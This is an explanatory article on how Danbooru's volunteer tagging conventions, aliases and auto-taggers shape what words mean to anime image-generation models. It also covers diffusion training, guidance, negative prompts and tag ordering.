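# How crowd-sourced tagging conventions become the concept vocabulary of generative models

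## How an image generator learns what words mean

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. It learns what words mean from millions of pictures, each with text that somebody once attached. Training adjusts the program until a piece of text produces the kind of picture it used to accompany. People wrote most of that text so that a search would find the picture, or so that a blind visitor to a web page would know what it showed. A model's concept vocabulary, the set of words and phrases that reliably change its output in a particular way, is therefore largely a by-product of how people label pictures for one another. For models that draw anime and illustration, the labels come mainly from Danbooru, an image board whose users tag every picture.

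### Pictures with words attached

An image generator trains on image-text pairs, and the text comes in several kinds. A tag is a short label from a shared list, such as "sword" or "stained glass", that people attach to an image so others can find it. A caption is any phrase or sentence that accompanies an image in training data. Alt text is the text a web page supplies in place of an image, for instance when a screen reader reads the page aloud. Most early web captions began as alt text because so much of it already existed.

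Alt text describes pictures unevenly. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) gathered 12.4 million images with their alt text for *Conceptual 12M*. One text, "Hand holding a fresh mangosteen", is a good caption. Another opens with four hashtags, continues with "Sea Turtle Wallpaper" and includes two signs of the zodiac. Two annotators scored a sample of 100 pairs from 1 to 5, and 76.6% scored 4 or better, meaning a good fit, though the small sample makes this figure rough. Conceptual Captions, an earlier and stricter collection about a quarter of the size, scored 90.3%.

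Strict caption cleaning limits which words a model can learn. The pipeline for the earlier collection replaced proper names with general words, so Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart both became "actor". A model trained on those captions can't link either name to a face, and it learns "actor" as whatever photographs of such people have in common. The word "mangosteen" appears 212 times in the later collection but never in the earlier one, and "sumo" appears 661 times in the later collection but only once in the earlier one.

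In July 2004, on a mailing list for information architects, Thomas Vander Wal coined the word *folksonomy* for the classification that develops when ordinary users label things. His *Folksonomy Coinage and Definition* (2007) calls it "the result of personal free tagging of information and objects" for the tagger's own later retrieval, done where others can see it. A taxonomy, by contrast, is a scheme of classes designed in advance. Danbooru falls between the two because its taggers are volunteers, but they use a common list, follow common rules, and tag for everyone who searches the site.

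### Learning to remove noise

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, the family of open models from which much of the anime scene descends. First an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them, reduces the training picture to a smaller grid of numbers, z. The training program then mixes a random amount of random noise into z. Meanwhile the text encoder turns the picture's text, y, into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A second network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the text vectors, and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the average squared error of that prediction:

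average of ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise actually added, zₜ the noisy grid at noise level t, τ(y) the encoded text, and ε_θ the network's guess.

The text influences the picture through cross-attention. At each place in the grid, the network computes how relevant each piece of the text is and draws in information accordingly. These scores form a map for each word, as *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) describes, and the maps can be displayed. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced a picture of a woman with glasses step by step. The map for "glasses" settled on the woman's head within the first four of thirty steps.

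To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using text vectors that now come from the user's prompt. The autoencoder then expands the finished grid into a full picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

Since 2021, most leading systems have replaced the older network with a transformer trained by flow matching, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Flow matching blends picture x₀ and noise x₁ along a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and trains the network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ instead of the noise. The network still learns what words mean in the same way, because its prediction depends on the text and its error is averaged over labelled pictures. Training has also become cheap. *Asuka-FM* (Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues, 2026) describes a small general-purpose model trained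 from scratch on 625,000 images, using one consumer graphics card for about 160 hours, at a computing cost under $55.

### What a word ends up meaning

The squared error has a consequence that matters for everything downstream. When several answers are possible, the guess with the lowest average squared error is their mean. So for a given text and a given noisy picture, the best prediction averages over all the training pictures that carried that text and could have produced that noise. A network that does this well has learned

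p(image | text as labelled)

which is the probability of each picture among those that people gave this text. Nothing in the training objective refers to a word's definition. A word means whatever its labelled images share, including things that nobody had in mind when they typed it.

Bayes' rule shows where the labellers enter:

p(image | text) = p(text | image) · p(image) / p(text)

The term p(image) describes the stock of pictures in the archive. The term p(text | image) is the chance that someone labeling a given picture attaches this text to it, which depends on taggers' habits. Suppose an archive has 100 beach pictures, 80 sunny and 20 overcast, and taggers put "beach" on every sunny one but on only 5 of the overcast ones, where the weather seemed more noticeable. The model's "beach" is then sunny 80 times in 85, or 94% of the time, although only 80% of the beaches in the archive were.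 This distortion arises even though every label is accurate, because taggers left "beach" off 15 of the overcast pictures.

No real network reaches this ideal exactly. Users write prompts that did not accompany any training picture, and the network has to generate images for them using what it learned about similar text. The text encoder determines which texts count as similar.

### Two kinds of text encoder

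*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to pick out which text in a batch belongs to which picture. Its vectors therefore reflect web labels before the image generator is trained on any pairs of its own, and they come from a matching task in which a few distinctive words are often enough to find the match.

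A language-model encoder, such as T5 or Qwen, learned from text by predicting missing or following words. It tends to handle long sentences and relations between things better, but if it was trained without images, the generator must learn what every word looks like from its own image-text pairs.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) found that CLIP and T5 encoders performed about equally on simple captions, but human raters preferred T5 on a set of hard, many-part prompts. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), Wang, Ge and colleagues isolated the encoder's effect more cleanly by training the same image model on the same 46 million pairs with different encoders. An automatic judge then scored how well the results matched 1,600 prompts. CLIP averaged 0.622 and T5 0.741. Mistral, a newer language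 model, scored only 0.675 when the researchers took its vectors from the last layer, as is customary, and 0.769 when they averaged over all layers. The T5 encoder was about thirteen times the size of the CLIP one, which partly explains the gap between them, but Zeng and colleagues found that a larger encoder from the same family did not necessarily do better.

Some developers want a model with knowledge of both language and images. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Qwen-Image's developers chose Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also takes images as input, partly because its language and visual representations were already aligned. Anima, a recent anime model trained on both Danbooru-style tags and sentences, uses a text-only Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, judging by the file list in ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima*.

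A better encoder still does not replace the labels. It may place "crimson" close to "scarlet", so that what the model learned from one carries over to the other, but the model has to learn what the colors look like from pictures.

### Guidance and the negative prompt

Drawing straight from p(image | text) tends to give loose results, so almost every generator exaggerates the influence of the prompt. The usual method is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program blanks out the label on a random share of the pictures, so that one network learns to remove noise both with a label and without. At each drawing step it then makes both predictions and combines them:

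guided estimate = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, c) − w · ε(xₜ, ∅)

- xₜ is the noisy picture at step t.
- c is the prompt, as encoded by the text encoder.
- ∅ is the empty prompt.
- ε(xₜ, c) is the network's estimate of the noise given the prompt.
- ε(xₜ, ∅) is its estimate given no prompt.
- w is the guidance weight; at w = 0 the empty prompt drops out.

The same formula can be written as ε(xₜ, ∅) + s · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)], with s = 1 + w. This form shows more clearly that the program finds the difference the prompt makes and multiplies it by s. Image software usually lets the user set s, labeled the CFG scale. ComfyUI Wiki recommends 4 to 5 for the standard Anima models. Wang and colleagues used 7 and noted that the setting could affect their scores more than the choice of encoder.

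Ho and Salimans tested the method on class labels such as dog breeds, and they found that stronger guidance buys fidelity at the expense of variety. In theory it favours pictures in proportion to

p(image | text) · p(text | image)^w

though they caution that a trained network only approximates this. The second factor is the labelling habit again, now raised to a power. In the invented beach archive, a sunny beach always got the tag and an overcast one got it a quarter of the time. With w = 3, a moderate setting, the overcast share falls from 6% to about 0.1%. Guidance takes a tendency in the labels and turns it into something close to a rule.

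A negative prompt is text that names what the picture should move away from. It needs no new machinery, because it simply takes the place of the empty prompt:

guided estimate = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, c₊) − w · ε(xₜ, c₋)

where c₊ is the ordinary prompt and c₋ the negative one. With "glasses" as c₋, the program computes how it would remove noise if glasses were wanted, and subtracts. Users have good reason to put an unwanted thing here and not write "without glasses" in the prompt itself: in the encoder comparison, CLIP scored 0.480 on prompts with negation, well under its own average, and T5 0.599.

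Subtracting a concept is less precise than forbidding it, however. Ban and colleagues found that the negative prompt "glasses" did not act on the woman's face until the eighth step, because the face has to form before there is anything on it to cancel. When they applied the negative prompt during the first three steps only, it could produce glasses in a picture that would otherwise have had none. A negative prompt also depends on the labels as much as an ordinary one does. The program can steer away from "blurry" only if enough people labelled blurry pictures with that word. At a CFG scale of 1, which ComfyUI Wiki gives for the fast Turbo version of Anima, w is zero and the negative prompt has no effect.

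### Changing the vocabulary of a finished model

Most people who want an anime model fine-tune an existing one, which means they continue training it on a new set of image-label pairs. The model keeps much of its general drawing skill, but the vocabulary it responds to shifts towards the new labels.

*Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes a large example. The team started from SDXL, a general model with two CLIP encoders that takes prompts in ordinary English. They kept its architecture but changed the text paired with the images, training version 0.1 on 7.5 million images labeled mostly with Danbooru tags. Training ran for 781,250 steps of 192 images each, or about twenty passes through the collection. The resulting model followed tags well but had trouble with ordinary sentences, especially long ones.

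An adapter is a small add-on file that teaches an existing model a new character, style or object. The commonest kind, the LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of corrections to them, which a user can load, weaken or remove. Developers can also merge such corrections into a release for good: ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0* (2026) lists a variant of the Aesthetic model for people who would rather have it without the extra style LoRAs. (Engineers also use "adapter" for the layer that connects a text encoder to the image network, which is something else.)

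### From community to prompt

How an anime generator responds to the word "sword" depends on decisions made at several earlier stages. A community decides what the tag covers and applies it to pictures. Someone then copies pictures and tags into a dataset and filters them. The dataset for *AnimeAdapter* (2026), an adapter for drawing consistent characters, keeps about 4.5 million of 9.1 million Danbooru records, leaving out sexual content and posts that don't show exactly one subject. A developer turns the remaining records into training text, either by choosing which tags to include and in what order, or by having a machine rewrite them as sentences, which is known as recaptioning. A model is then trained on that text. A prompt works to the extent that the person typing it uses words as they were used in the training text.

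## How tagging communities define and apply their tags

Two people who name the same thing usually pick different words. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favored the same term less than 20% of the time. They estimated that a system that accepts only its designer's favorite word would fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations. They proposed unlimited aliasing, in which the system accepts every word people try and connects it to the right object. They reported that rich lists of aliases could raise success rates three- to fivefold (quoted by Durusau on the blog *Another Word For It*).

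In a picture archive, one person tags a picture and another later searches for it, perhaps using a different word. When a model trains on the archive's tags, the person writing a prompt is in the searcher's position and is just as likely to choose a word the taggers didn't use.

### What free tagging settles

Most tagging sites of the 2000s let users choose their own words. On Delicious, a site for saving web bookmarks, and on the photo site Flickr, users applied tags "in a totally uncoordinated fashion", according to *Emergent Community Structure in Social Tagging Systems* (2008). *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies* (2009) describes the result as a "flat space of names", where no tag is officially broader than another or equivalent to it. Instagram hashtags work much the same way, since whoever posts the picture makes up the labels.

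The mix of tags on a page stabilizes as more people bookmark it. For *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, Golder and Huberman collected the complete Delicious histories of 212 popular web pages in June 2005, with 19,422 bookmarks in all. Once a page had about 100 bookmarks, each tag's share of all the tags on it barely changed.

They explain this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. If r of the n balls are red, the chance of adding another red one is r/n, so a color that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Early draws affect the red share much more than late ones. With 100 balls in the urn, one more changes the share by less than a percentage point. The share always settles, but at a different value each time someone runs the process.

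Imitation may help explain why the shares of a page's tags settled on Delicious, because the site showed users the tags that others had most often given the page. But the shares of less common tags also settled, and the site didn't show those, so Golder and Huberman attribute the pattern partly to the taggers' shared background. To the extent that imitation is responsible, luck partly determines which of two synonyms becomes the common one.

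Even when each tag's share of use is stable, people may still be using different words for the same thing. If "television" and "tv" held steady at 60% and 40%, a search for one would still miss every page tagged only with the other. Golder and Huberman also point out that some words have several related meanings, such as "window", which can mean the hole in the wall or the pane of glass. They add that people differ in how specific their tags are, so a search for "cats" misses an article tagged only "cheetah".

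Users can fix some inconsistent tagging themselves. *Enhancing Navigation on Wikipedia with Social Tags* (2012) recommends the method used by LibraryThing, a book-cataloging site that lets users mark tags such as "science fiction" and "sci-fi" as synonyms. At the time, 19,941 people had used the science fiction tag and its aliases 691,346 times. Danbooru goes much further in correcting its tags.

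### A board for reposted pictures

A programmer known as Albert launched Danbooru in May 2005. It began as a place for friends to store pictures they liked, according to a long-time user quoted in the *Danbooru* entry on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture. Most of its pictures are anime-style fan art that users repost from other sites, mainly Twitter and the Japanese art site Pixiv. In March 2007 the administrator took the site offline temporarily and released its source code, which other people used to open their own boards. Albert handed the site over to evazion, a long-time administrator, in 2019. The site went offline again for a week in November 2026 after a security breach.

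The related boards, or boorus, vary in how closely they follow Danbooru. Gelbooru automatically imports every Danbooru post. e621, a board for furry art that opened in 2007, holds more than 5 million images and has its own tags and rules. Derpibooru has collected over 3.4 million pieces of My Little Pony fan art since 2012.

Danbooru had more than 10 million images by December 2025. The best measure of its tagging comes from a series of yearly copies made for machine learning. The latest, *Danbooru2021* (Anonymous, the Danbooru community and Gwern Branwen, 2022), holds 4.9 million images and 162 million tags.

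| Copy, to the end of | Images (millions) | Tags (millions) | Tags per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.94 | 77.5 | 26 |
| 2018 | 3.33 | 92.7 | 28 |
| 2019 | 3.69 | 108 | 29 |
| 2020 | 4.23 | 130 | 31 |
| 2021 | 4.9 | 162 | 33 |

The average number of tags per picture rises every year. Either users are tagging new uploads more fully or they keep adding tags to old ones, and it's impossible to tell which from the totals. Pixiv, where many of the pictures come from, allows at most 10 tags on a work. Pixiv's *The Word "Tag" as the Tag* describes users competing to fill the free slots on famous artists' pictures, while the artist can delete or lock tags.

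Golder and Huberman's finding about Delicious also carries over only partly to Danbooru because the two sites store tags differently. On Delicious, a hundred people could each give the same page their own tags, which produced a set of proportions. A Danbooru picture has one shared list of tags, and a tag is either on it or not. When two users disagree about whether a hairstyle counts as "twintails", only one of them can get their way, so there is good reason to write definitions.

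### What a definition decides

Danbooru sorts its tags into five categories:

- **Artist** tags name whoever made the picture.
- **Character** tags name who is in it.
- **Copyright** tags name the series or game it draws on, or "original" if there is none.
- **General** tags cover what a viewer can see, such as hair, clothing, poses and objects.
- **Meta** tags describe the file or the post, such as "highres" for a large image or "scan" for one that somebody scanned from paper.

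Danbooru users can write a wiki page for any tag. *Danbooru Full Wiki Dataset*, a copy from June 2024, contains 1,322,381 tags and 189,161 wiki pages, so at most about one tag in seven had a page. Of the 50 newest pages, 16 had no text, and most of those were for characters. Character names can often do without a definition, but thousands of strangers need one to apply a hairstyle tag consistently.

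The tag "twintails" is for hair tied into two tails, one of the most common styles in anime. Under the wiki's rule, all of the hair must be in the tails except the bangs and the sidelocks, the strands that hang in front of the ears. If any other hair hangs loose, the right tag is "two side up". Many English speakers would call both styles pigtails. The wiki page also lists Japanese, Chinese and Korean names for the style, which helps users who find a picture under a foreign label. By spring 2026 the tag was on 1,151,779 pictures. To the extent that taggers followed the rule, a model trained on those pictures learns "twintails" as a style with no loose hair at the back.

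Taggers define clothing tags in a similar way. "Thighhighs" are stockings that reach the thigh, while "over-kneehighs" end just above the knee. The tag "monochrome" means that one color, such as sepia or blue, predominates in a picture. If the picture has shades of grey as well as black and white, taggers should add "greyscale". If an anime model produces a blue picture when prompted with only "monochrome", the result fits the tag's definition.

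Some rules concern which tags may go together. "Comic" applies to any sequential art, from a four-panel strip to a page of manga. Under the wiki's rules, taggers should not combine it with framing tags such as "from side", "straight-on" or "cowboy shot" (a view of a figure from about mid-thigh up) unless the comic shows only one character. This helps people searching the archive, because a six-panel page might contain six different views and would clutter the results for each. As a result, a comic page full of side views usually has no "from side" tag. A user who prompts a model trained on these labels with both tags is therefore asking for a combination that was rare in its training data, even if the archive contains many such pages.

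### Aliases, implications and votes

Danbooru handles synonyms with aliases, which replace one tag with another when a user tags a picture or searches. *danbooru e621*, a hobbyist's list of aliases from the two boards, maps "forelocks" to "sidelocks" and "loose blouse" to "loose shirt". The first alias loses little, but the second discards a distinction that some people would want, because the tags no longer record which loose shirts were blouses. A model trained on these tags has to get the difference from somewhere else, such as its text encoder.

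The June 2024 copy contained 38,454 aliases, and the 50 newest appear to be almost entirely artists' names. Artists often change their pen names, so the aliases need updating. That month, users aliased one spelling of an artist's name to another, then reversed the direction within about three hours.

An implication adds a broader tag whenever a narrower one is present. If a user tags a picture "holding tripod", the site adds both "holding" and "tripod". With a rule like this, a search for "cats" would also find an item tagged only "cheetah". Implications work in only one direction, so tagging a picture "tripod" doesn't add "holding tripod". The June 2024 copy had 24,569 implications. Under the wiki's rules, some broad tags should never be used alone. According to the entry for "cover", reproduced in *booru tags*, taggers should choose a specific kind, such as "album cover" or "magazine cover",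 each of which implies "cover".

Words with several meanings are harder to use as tags. "Garters" can refer to bands that hold up stockings, to the straps of a garter belt or to straps around the thigh. Danbooru's users removed the tag from every picture, and its page now lists a separate tag to use for each meaning. They also deprecated "striped", which could describe almost anything in a picture. Taggers now use more specific tags, such as "striped shirt", "striped background", "striped skin" and "striped fur".

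To change any of these rules, a user files a bulk update request, a short list of commands that opens a forum topic where others discuss the change and vote. *help:bur notice*, a help page from a smaller board with the same system, explains the commands:

- `alias` makes one tag a permanent synonym for another.
- `imply` makes one tag bring another with it.
- `rename` moves every picture from an old tag to a new one but doesn't connect the words afterwards.
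- `update` replaces a tag with one or more others wherever it occurs.
- `category` moves a tag to a different category.
- `nuke` removes a tag altogether, and the page asks users to save it for "a matter of life and death".

All of these commands treat every picture with a given tag alike, so they can merge two tags in moments but can't split one. To separate the "striped" pictures that show a shirt from those that show a wall, people have to look at them or rely on a program to classify them. A fine distinction that nobody drew early on may therefore take years of work to recover.

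### What searching leaves out

Booru users can combine tags in a search and exclude others, for instance "twintails" with "striped shirt" but without "comic", to get very specific results. Taggers therefore concentrate on traits that somebody might search for. Of the 50 most common tags in June 2024, nine were about hair or hair ornaments, and "long hair" alone was on 3.9 million pictures. Only two described a setting, "simple background" and "white background", and none described the lighting. Much of this reflects what anime artists draw, but every picture has lighting, and taggers still mention it far less often than hair.

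Branwen, in *Danbooru2021*, judges that almost all the tags on Danbooru's pictures are correct but that many are missing. He did not measure how many, but from looking over images and some of the rarer tags, he guesses that the rarer tags appear on less than 10% of the pictures they should. If that is right, a rare tag on 1,000 pictures is missing from more than 9,000 others.

The way people use the site makes this imbalance likely. A picture with a wrong tag turns up in searches for that tag, where someone who cares about the subject will see it and can fix it. A picture that is missing the tag doesn't appear in those searches, so the people most likely to add it don't see it there. Golder and Huberman made the same point about synonyms, noting that a searcher can't know how many relevant items a query missed.

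Danbooru users can add the tag "tagme" to a picture that they think needs more tags, and the site removes it automatically once the picture has 30 tags. In spring 2026, only 2,306 pictures had the "tagme" tag. Reaching 30 tags is weak evidence that a picture's rare traits have been tagged, since a tagger can get there with hair, eyes, clothes and expression before tagging anything in the background.

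### Who decides

The number of volunteers who take part in a tagging decision varies enormously between boards. On the image board for the web serial *The Wandering Inn*, the conventions are one user's habits, "because barely anyone else does it", according to the Wandering Inn Wiki's *Booru:Tagging Guideline*. A model trained on that board would learn one person's vocabulary. Danbooru has far more people to correct one another, but those who write the wiki and vote on requests are still self-selected.

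Danbooru gives its most active users more power over which pictures it keeps. According to Fanlore, the site hides a new picture as deleted unless a user with approval rights accepts it within three days. Users earn the right to approve pictures, or to skip the review, by posting a lot of art that others accept. The site discourages artists from posting their own work because it considers them poor judges of its quality. Users also repost art without permission, even when artists have asked them not to, and artists who want a picture removed now have to file a formal copyright request. As a result, the artist, who knows best what a picture depicts, often has no part in tagging it, whereas on Pixiv the artist has the final say over the tags.

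Danbooru's taggers aren't supposed to record opinions such as "awesome" or "sexy", and each picture gets a separate rating for how explicit it is. The ban keeps out a lot of noise, but even tags for visible features can follow contested rules. Fanlore's editors object that Danbooru's policy requires taggers to label characters by "biological sex". Bridget, a character in the game series *Guilty Gear*, is a trans woman, but Danbooru's taggers label her a boy. The site also has a "male focus" tag for pictures mainly about men, but its users deleted the matching "female focus" tag.

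Fanlore's editors conclude that the site caters mainly to heterosexual men and that hostility to women and queer people is arguably built into it, but they offer no survey of its users. The tagging rules they cite are more concrete evidence. Those rules matter even to someone who rejects the wider charge, because a model trained on the tags can learn the policy about Bridget whether or not its developers agree with it.

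### What a copy freezes

Danbooru keeps changing after somebody copies it to train a model. Branwen published each yearly copy in January or February of the following year, partly to give the labels on recent uploads time to settle. The delay helps with the newest pictures, but the copy still doesn't include later tagging decisions. In 2025 he was unsure whether he would make any more copies, partly because users wanted updates more than once a year. NovelAI, whose anime models came out in October 2022, apparently keeps its own up-to-date copy, but each model it releases still reflects the tags as they stood when its training data was collected.

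Suppose one model trained on Danbooru before users deprecated "striped" and another trained afterwards. The older model learned "striped" from pictures with that tag, while the newer one learned "striped shirt" and "striped background" and can respond to "striped" alone only as far as its text encoder connects the word to those phrases. A prompt that uses "striped" alone may work better in the older model, and the user couldn't tell why from the wording. Danbooru's ratings have also changed, from three levels in the 2021 copy to four on the site now.

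Users may also apply a tag before anyone has written its definition. According to *danbooru wiki 2606*, a copy of the wiki from June 2026, the page for "athletic tape", the kind that supports joints and muscles, dates only from the first of that month, so anyone who used the tag earlier had no written rule to follow. The "twintails" page dates from August 2005, but users were still editing it in October 2025. The number of pictures with that tag grew by 40% in less than two years, from 821,274 in June 2024. A model trained on the earlier set can't learn from the additions without further training.

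Even a single copy mixes conventions from different years, because old pictures reflect a new distinction only if people go back and retag them. Golder and Huberman described a small-scale case, a Delicious user who began using a certain tag at around the 2,500th bookmark. If the tag marked a new distinction, the user would have had to reconsider all the earlier bookmarks to apply it consistently. Danbooru has many people to share this work, but it also has millions of pictures. A 2021 copy can therefore contain a picture still tagged as it was in 2007 alongside one that follows the latest rules, and a model trained on that copy learns a blend of the two. The wiki that users consult when they write prompts shows only the current rules.

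## How tags are turned into training text

Park and colleagues list the Danbooru tags for an example picture, the artist Yutazou's drawing of Remilia Scarlet, a character from the *Touhou* games. The tags include `1girl`, `solo`, `bat_wings`, `wings`, `red_eyes`, `looking_at_viewer`, `white_background` and `bad_pixiv_id`. Their order does not affect searches on the site, but an image generator trains on a string of text, so a developer has to decide which tags to include, in what order, and how many to use each time the model trains on the picture.

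### Choosing pictures and cleaning tags

Park and colleagues filtered their copy of Danbooru, removing pictures smaller than 768 by 768 pixels and a few that were enormous or extremely long and thin. They kept comics and crude drawings, which developers often throw out. As a result, Illustrious can draw a two-panel comic when a prompt contains the tag "2koma".

The remaining pictures still have to match their tags. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on square images, so their program cropped the top and bottom off any tall picture. *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion* (2022), a technical post about NovelAI's first image models, reports that a picture of a king tagged "crown" often had no crown in it after cropping. NovelAI instead sorted pictures into groups by shape and drew each training batch from a single group, so cropping usually removed less than 32 pixels.

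Developers can also leave out a whole category of tags. According to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a community guide, NovelAI left artists' names out of the training text for its first anime model but included them for V3, released in November 2023. V3's users could ask for an artist's style by name, without an adapter. Park and colleagues defend including names on ethical grounds, arguing that hiding them lets people generate an artist's style without giving credit. But including them makes it easier to copy a particular artist on request.

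The tags that remain need cleaning. `looking_at_viewer` loses its underscores. `bad_pixiv_id` records a broken link to the source, which is nothing a model could draw. Other tags mean little outside the site. NovelAI's user guide, *Tagging*, lists several that the company renamed. "V" became "peace sign", and "tachi-e", a Japanese term for a standing portrait of a character, became "character image". NovelAI also replaced emoticons that contain a vertical bar, because its software uses the bar to separate prompts for mixing. Both `:|` and `;|` became "neutral face", so the tag no longer records the wink in `;|`. Someone who copies a tag from Danbooru's wiki may therefore type something that never appeared in the training text.

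Boards also use different names for the same thing. Anima's developers tell users to prefer Gelbooru's version of a tag where it differs from Danbooru's. In *Tagging question*, a post on the model's forum, Volnovik said they had been unable to open Gelbooru or find a comparison, and asked what the differences were.

### How auto-taggers fill gaps

A machine-written description of the Remilia picture mentions a skirt and high-heeled shoes that are missing from the picture's tags. Developers can fill such gaps with an auto-tagger, a classifier that learns from human tags and then tags new images.

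In *Illustration2Vec*, Matsui and Saito (2015) presented an early program for tagging images automatically. According to *Danbooru2021*, they trained it on 1.287 million images to recognize 1,539 tags, and its overall precision was 32.2%, meaning that about one in three of the tags it assigned matched the human ones.

The network calculates a score x for each tag, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because one picture can show both a smile and a ribbon. Whoever runs the tagger sets a threshold, and the program applies every tag whose probability is above it.

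KichangKim, who made the tagger DeepDanbooru as a hobby, used a threshold of 0.5. KichangKim downloaded 3.3 million pictures from Danbooru, dropped those with too few tags, and trained on about 1.9 million. Dropping them makes sense because an auto-tagger normally treats a missing tag as evidence that the trait is absent, so pictures with few tags would provide a lot of false evidence. KichangKim had no accuracy figure for pictures outside the training set, and chose between versions by looking at their results on some favorite images.

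Several newer taggers build on the WD taggers, made by a developer known as SmilingWolf. *WD EVA02-Large Tagger v3* describes a version trained on Danbooru pictures up to February 2024. The training data excludes pictures with fewer than 10 general tags and any tag with fewer than 600 pictures.

Developers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of the human tags that the program found:

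F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Micro-F1 pools the results for every tag on every picture, so common tags dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores of individual tags, so a rare tag counts as much as a common one like "long hair". The WD tagger's macro-F1 was 0.477. An older version had an F1 of 0.677, according to *wd v1 4 vit tagger v2*, but SmilingWolf changed the measure between versions, so the lower figure doesn't mean the tagger got worse.

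In November 2026, the best model in DeepGHS's *AnimeTimm*, a collection of open taggers, had a micro-F1 of 0.697 and a macro-F1 of 0.580 at a threshold of 0.40. Redstonexs (2026) got similar results in *Kagami-24k*, which compared taggers on 11,639 posts too recent for any of the rival models to have trained on. Kagami-24k had a micro-F1 of 0.671, against 0.637 for SmilingWolf's EVA02 model. Redstonexs chose the thresholds using the same posts, so both scores are somewhat too high.

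When a model scores near 0.7, part of the shortfall comes from tags that people left out. *Danbooru Tagger*, a model whose data runs to November 2025, has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.73 on general tags. For a picture with 30 general tags, it would find about 22 and add about 15 that people hadn't used. Some of the 15 would be mistakes, and others would describe visible things that nobody tagged. Both count as errors in the score. The same model has a micro-F1 of 0.91 for characters' names, probably in part because people rarely leave out the name of a character they recognize.

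The threshold affects how well an auto-tagger can fill gaps. The tagger learns how likely people are to apply a tag to a picture, or p(text | image). Suppose people tag "ribbon" on only 30% of the pictures that show one, with no visible pattern to their choices. A well-calibrated tagger gives each of these pictures a probability of about 0.3, so it tags none of them at a threshold of 0.5 and all of them at 0.25. Redstonexs suggests 0.37 for the best macro-F1 and 0.54 for the best micro-F1, and choosing between them partly means deciding how many seldom-used tags to include.

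A tagger can't add tags outside its list at any threshold. In Redstonexs's earlier *danbooru-tagger-v1*, the WD tagger could produce only 50.6% of the tags in the 11,639 new posts. Redstonexs's own taggers can produce 91.4%, but they learned most of their 24,000 tags from fewer than 1,000 examples each, and almost none of these tags had enough test pictures to be checked. Auto-tagging therefore adds many more common tags than rare ones to the training text, although Branwen judged that the rare ones have the largest gaps.

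Developers also fill gaps with these tools less often than their availability might suggest. Park and colleagues compare ten anime models and list an auto-tagger in the preparation of only one, Neta Art XL. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) says that NovelAI's dataset "was enriched with highly detailed, tag-based labels" but doesn't explain whether people or programs added them.

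### Carrying a vocabulary to other pictures

An auto-tagger can also tag pictures that never appeared on a booru. For *Towards the Automatic Anime Characters Creation with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Jin, Zhang and colleagues collected about 42,000 faces from Getchu, a site that sells Japanese games, because they wanted cleaner pictures than image boards offered. The faces had no tags, so the researchers ran Illustration2Vec on them and kept 34 tags, including "twintails", "drill hair" and "blush". They took the most probable option for hair and eye color and used a threshold of 0.25 for traits that can occur together.

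Jin and colleagues then trained a generator on 31,255 of the faces and put it on a public website. Visitors could ask for "drill hair" because booru users had named the style and a program had found it in game art. The generator also kept the vocabulary's separate tags for white, silver and gray hair, and it often got these colors wrong. The researchers note that people also have trouble telling them apart.

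KichangKim found that DeepDanbooru also works on some photographs, especially those of people in costume. It labels them using only tags that booru users needed for drawings.

When training data combines archives, one word may have two definitions. NovelAI's models from V4 on use dataset tags to separate the archives. A prompt that begins with "fur dataset" produces furry art, and the website's Furry mode also takes its tag suggestions from the furry dataset.

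### Tag order

Park and colleagues adopted an order from NovelAI:

person count, character names, rating, general tags, artist, score, year

If the Remilia picture is rated "general" and has a fairly high score and a recent date, its string begins "1girl, remilia scarlet, general", continues with "bat wings", "red eyes" and the other visible traits, and ends with "yutazou, good quality, recent". The developers added the last two items themselves, basing the quality word on the picture's Danbooru score and the year word on its date. The five year words range from "oldest", for pictures up to about 2017, to "newest", for those from about 2023. NovelAI uses the year itself, so "year 2014" in a prompt moves the style towards that year's art.

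Park and colleagues believe that the fixed order works like instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on consistently formatted requests so that it responds well to that format. A model trained on ordered tags can learn, for example, that a name straight after the person count is probably a character's. They don't report a comparison with shuffled tags, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

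Order can also affect how strongly a tag works. NovelAI tells users of V3 and earlier models that a tag should have more effect the earlier it appears. CLIP's text encoder may partly explain this, because the vector it produces for each word depends only on that word and the ones before it. An early tag can therefore influence more of the vectors than a late one.

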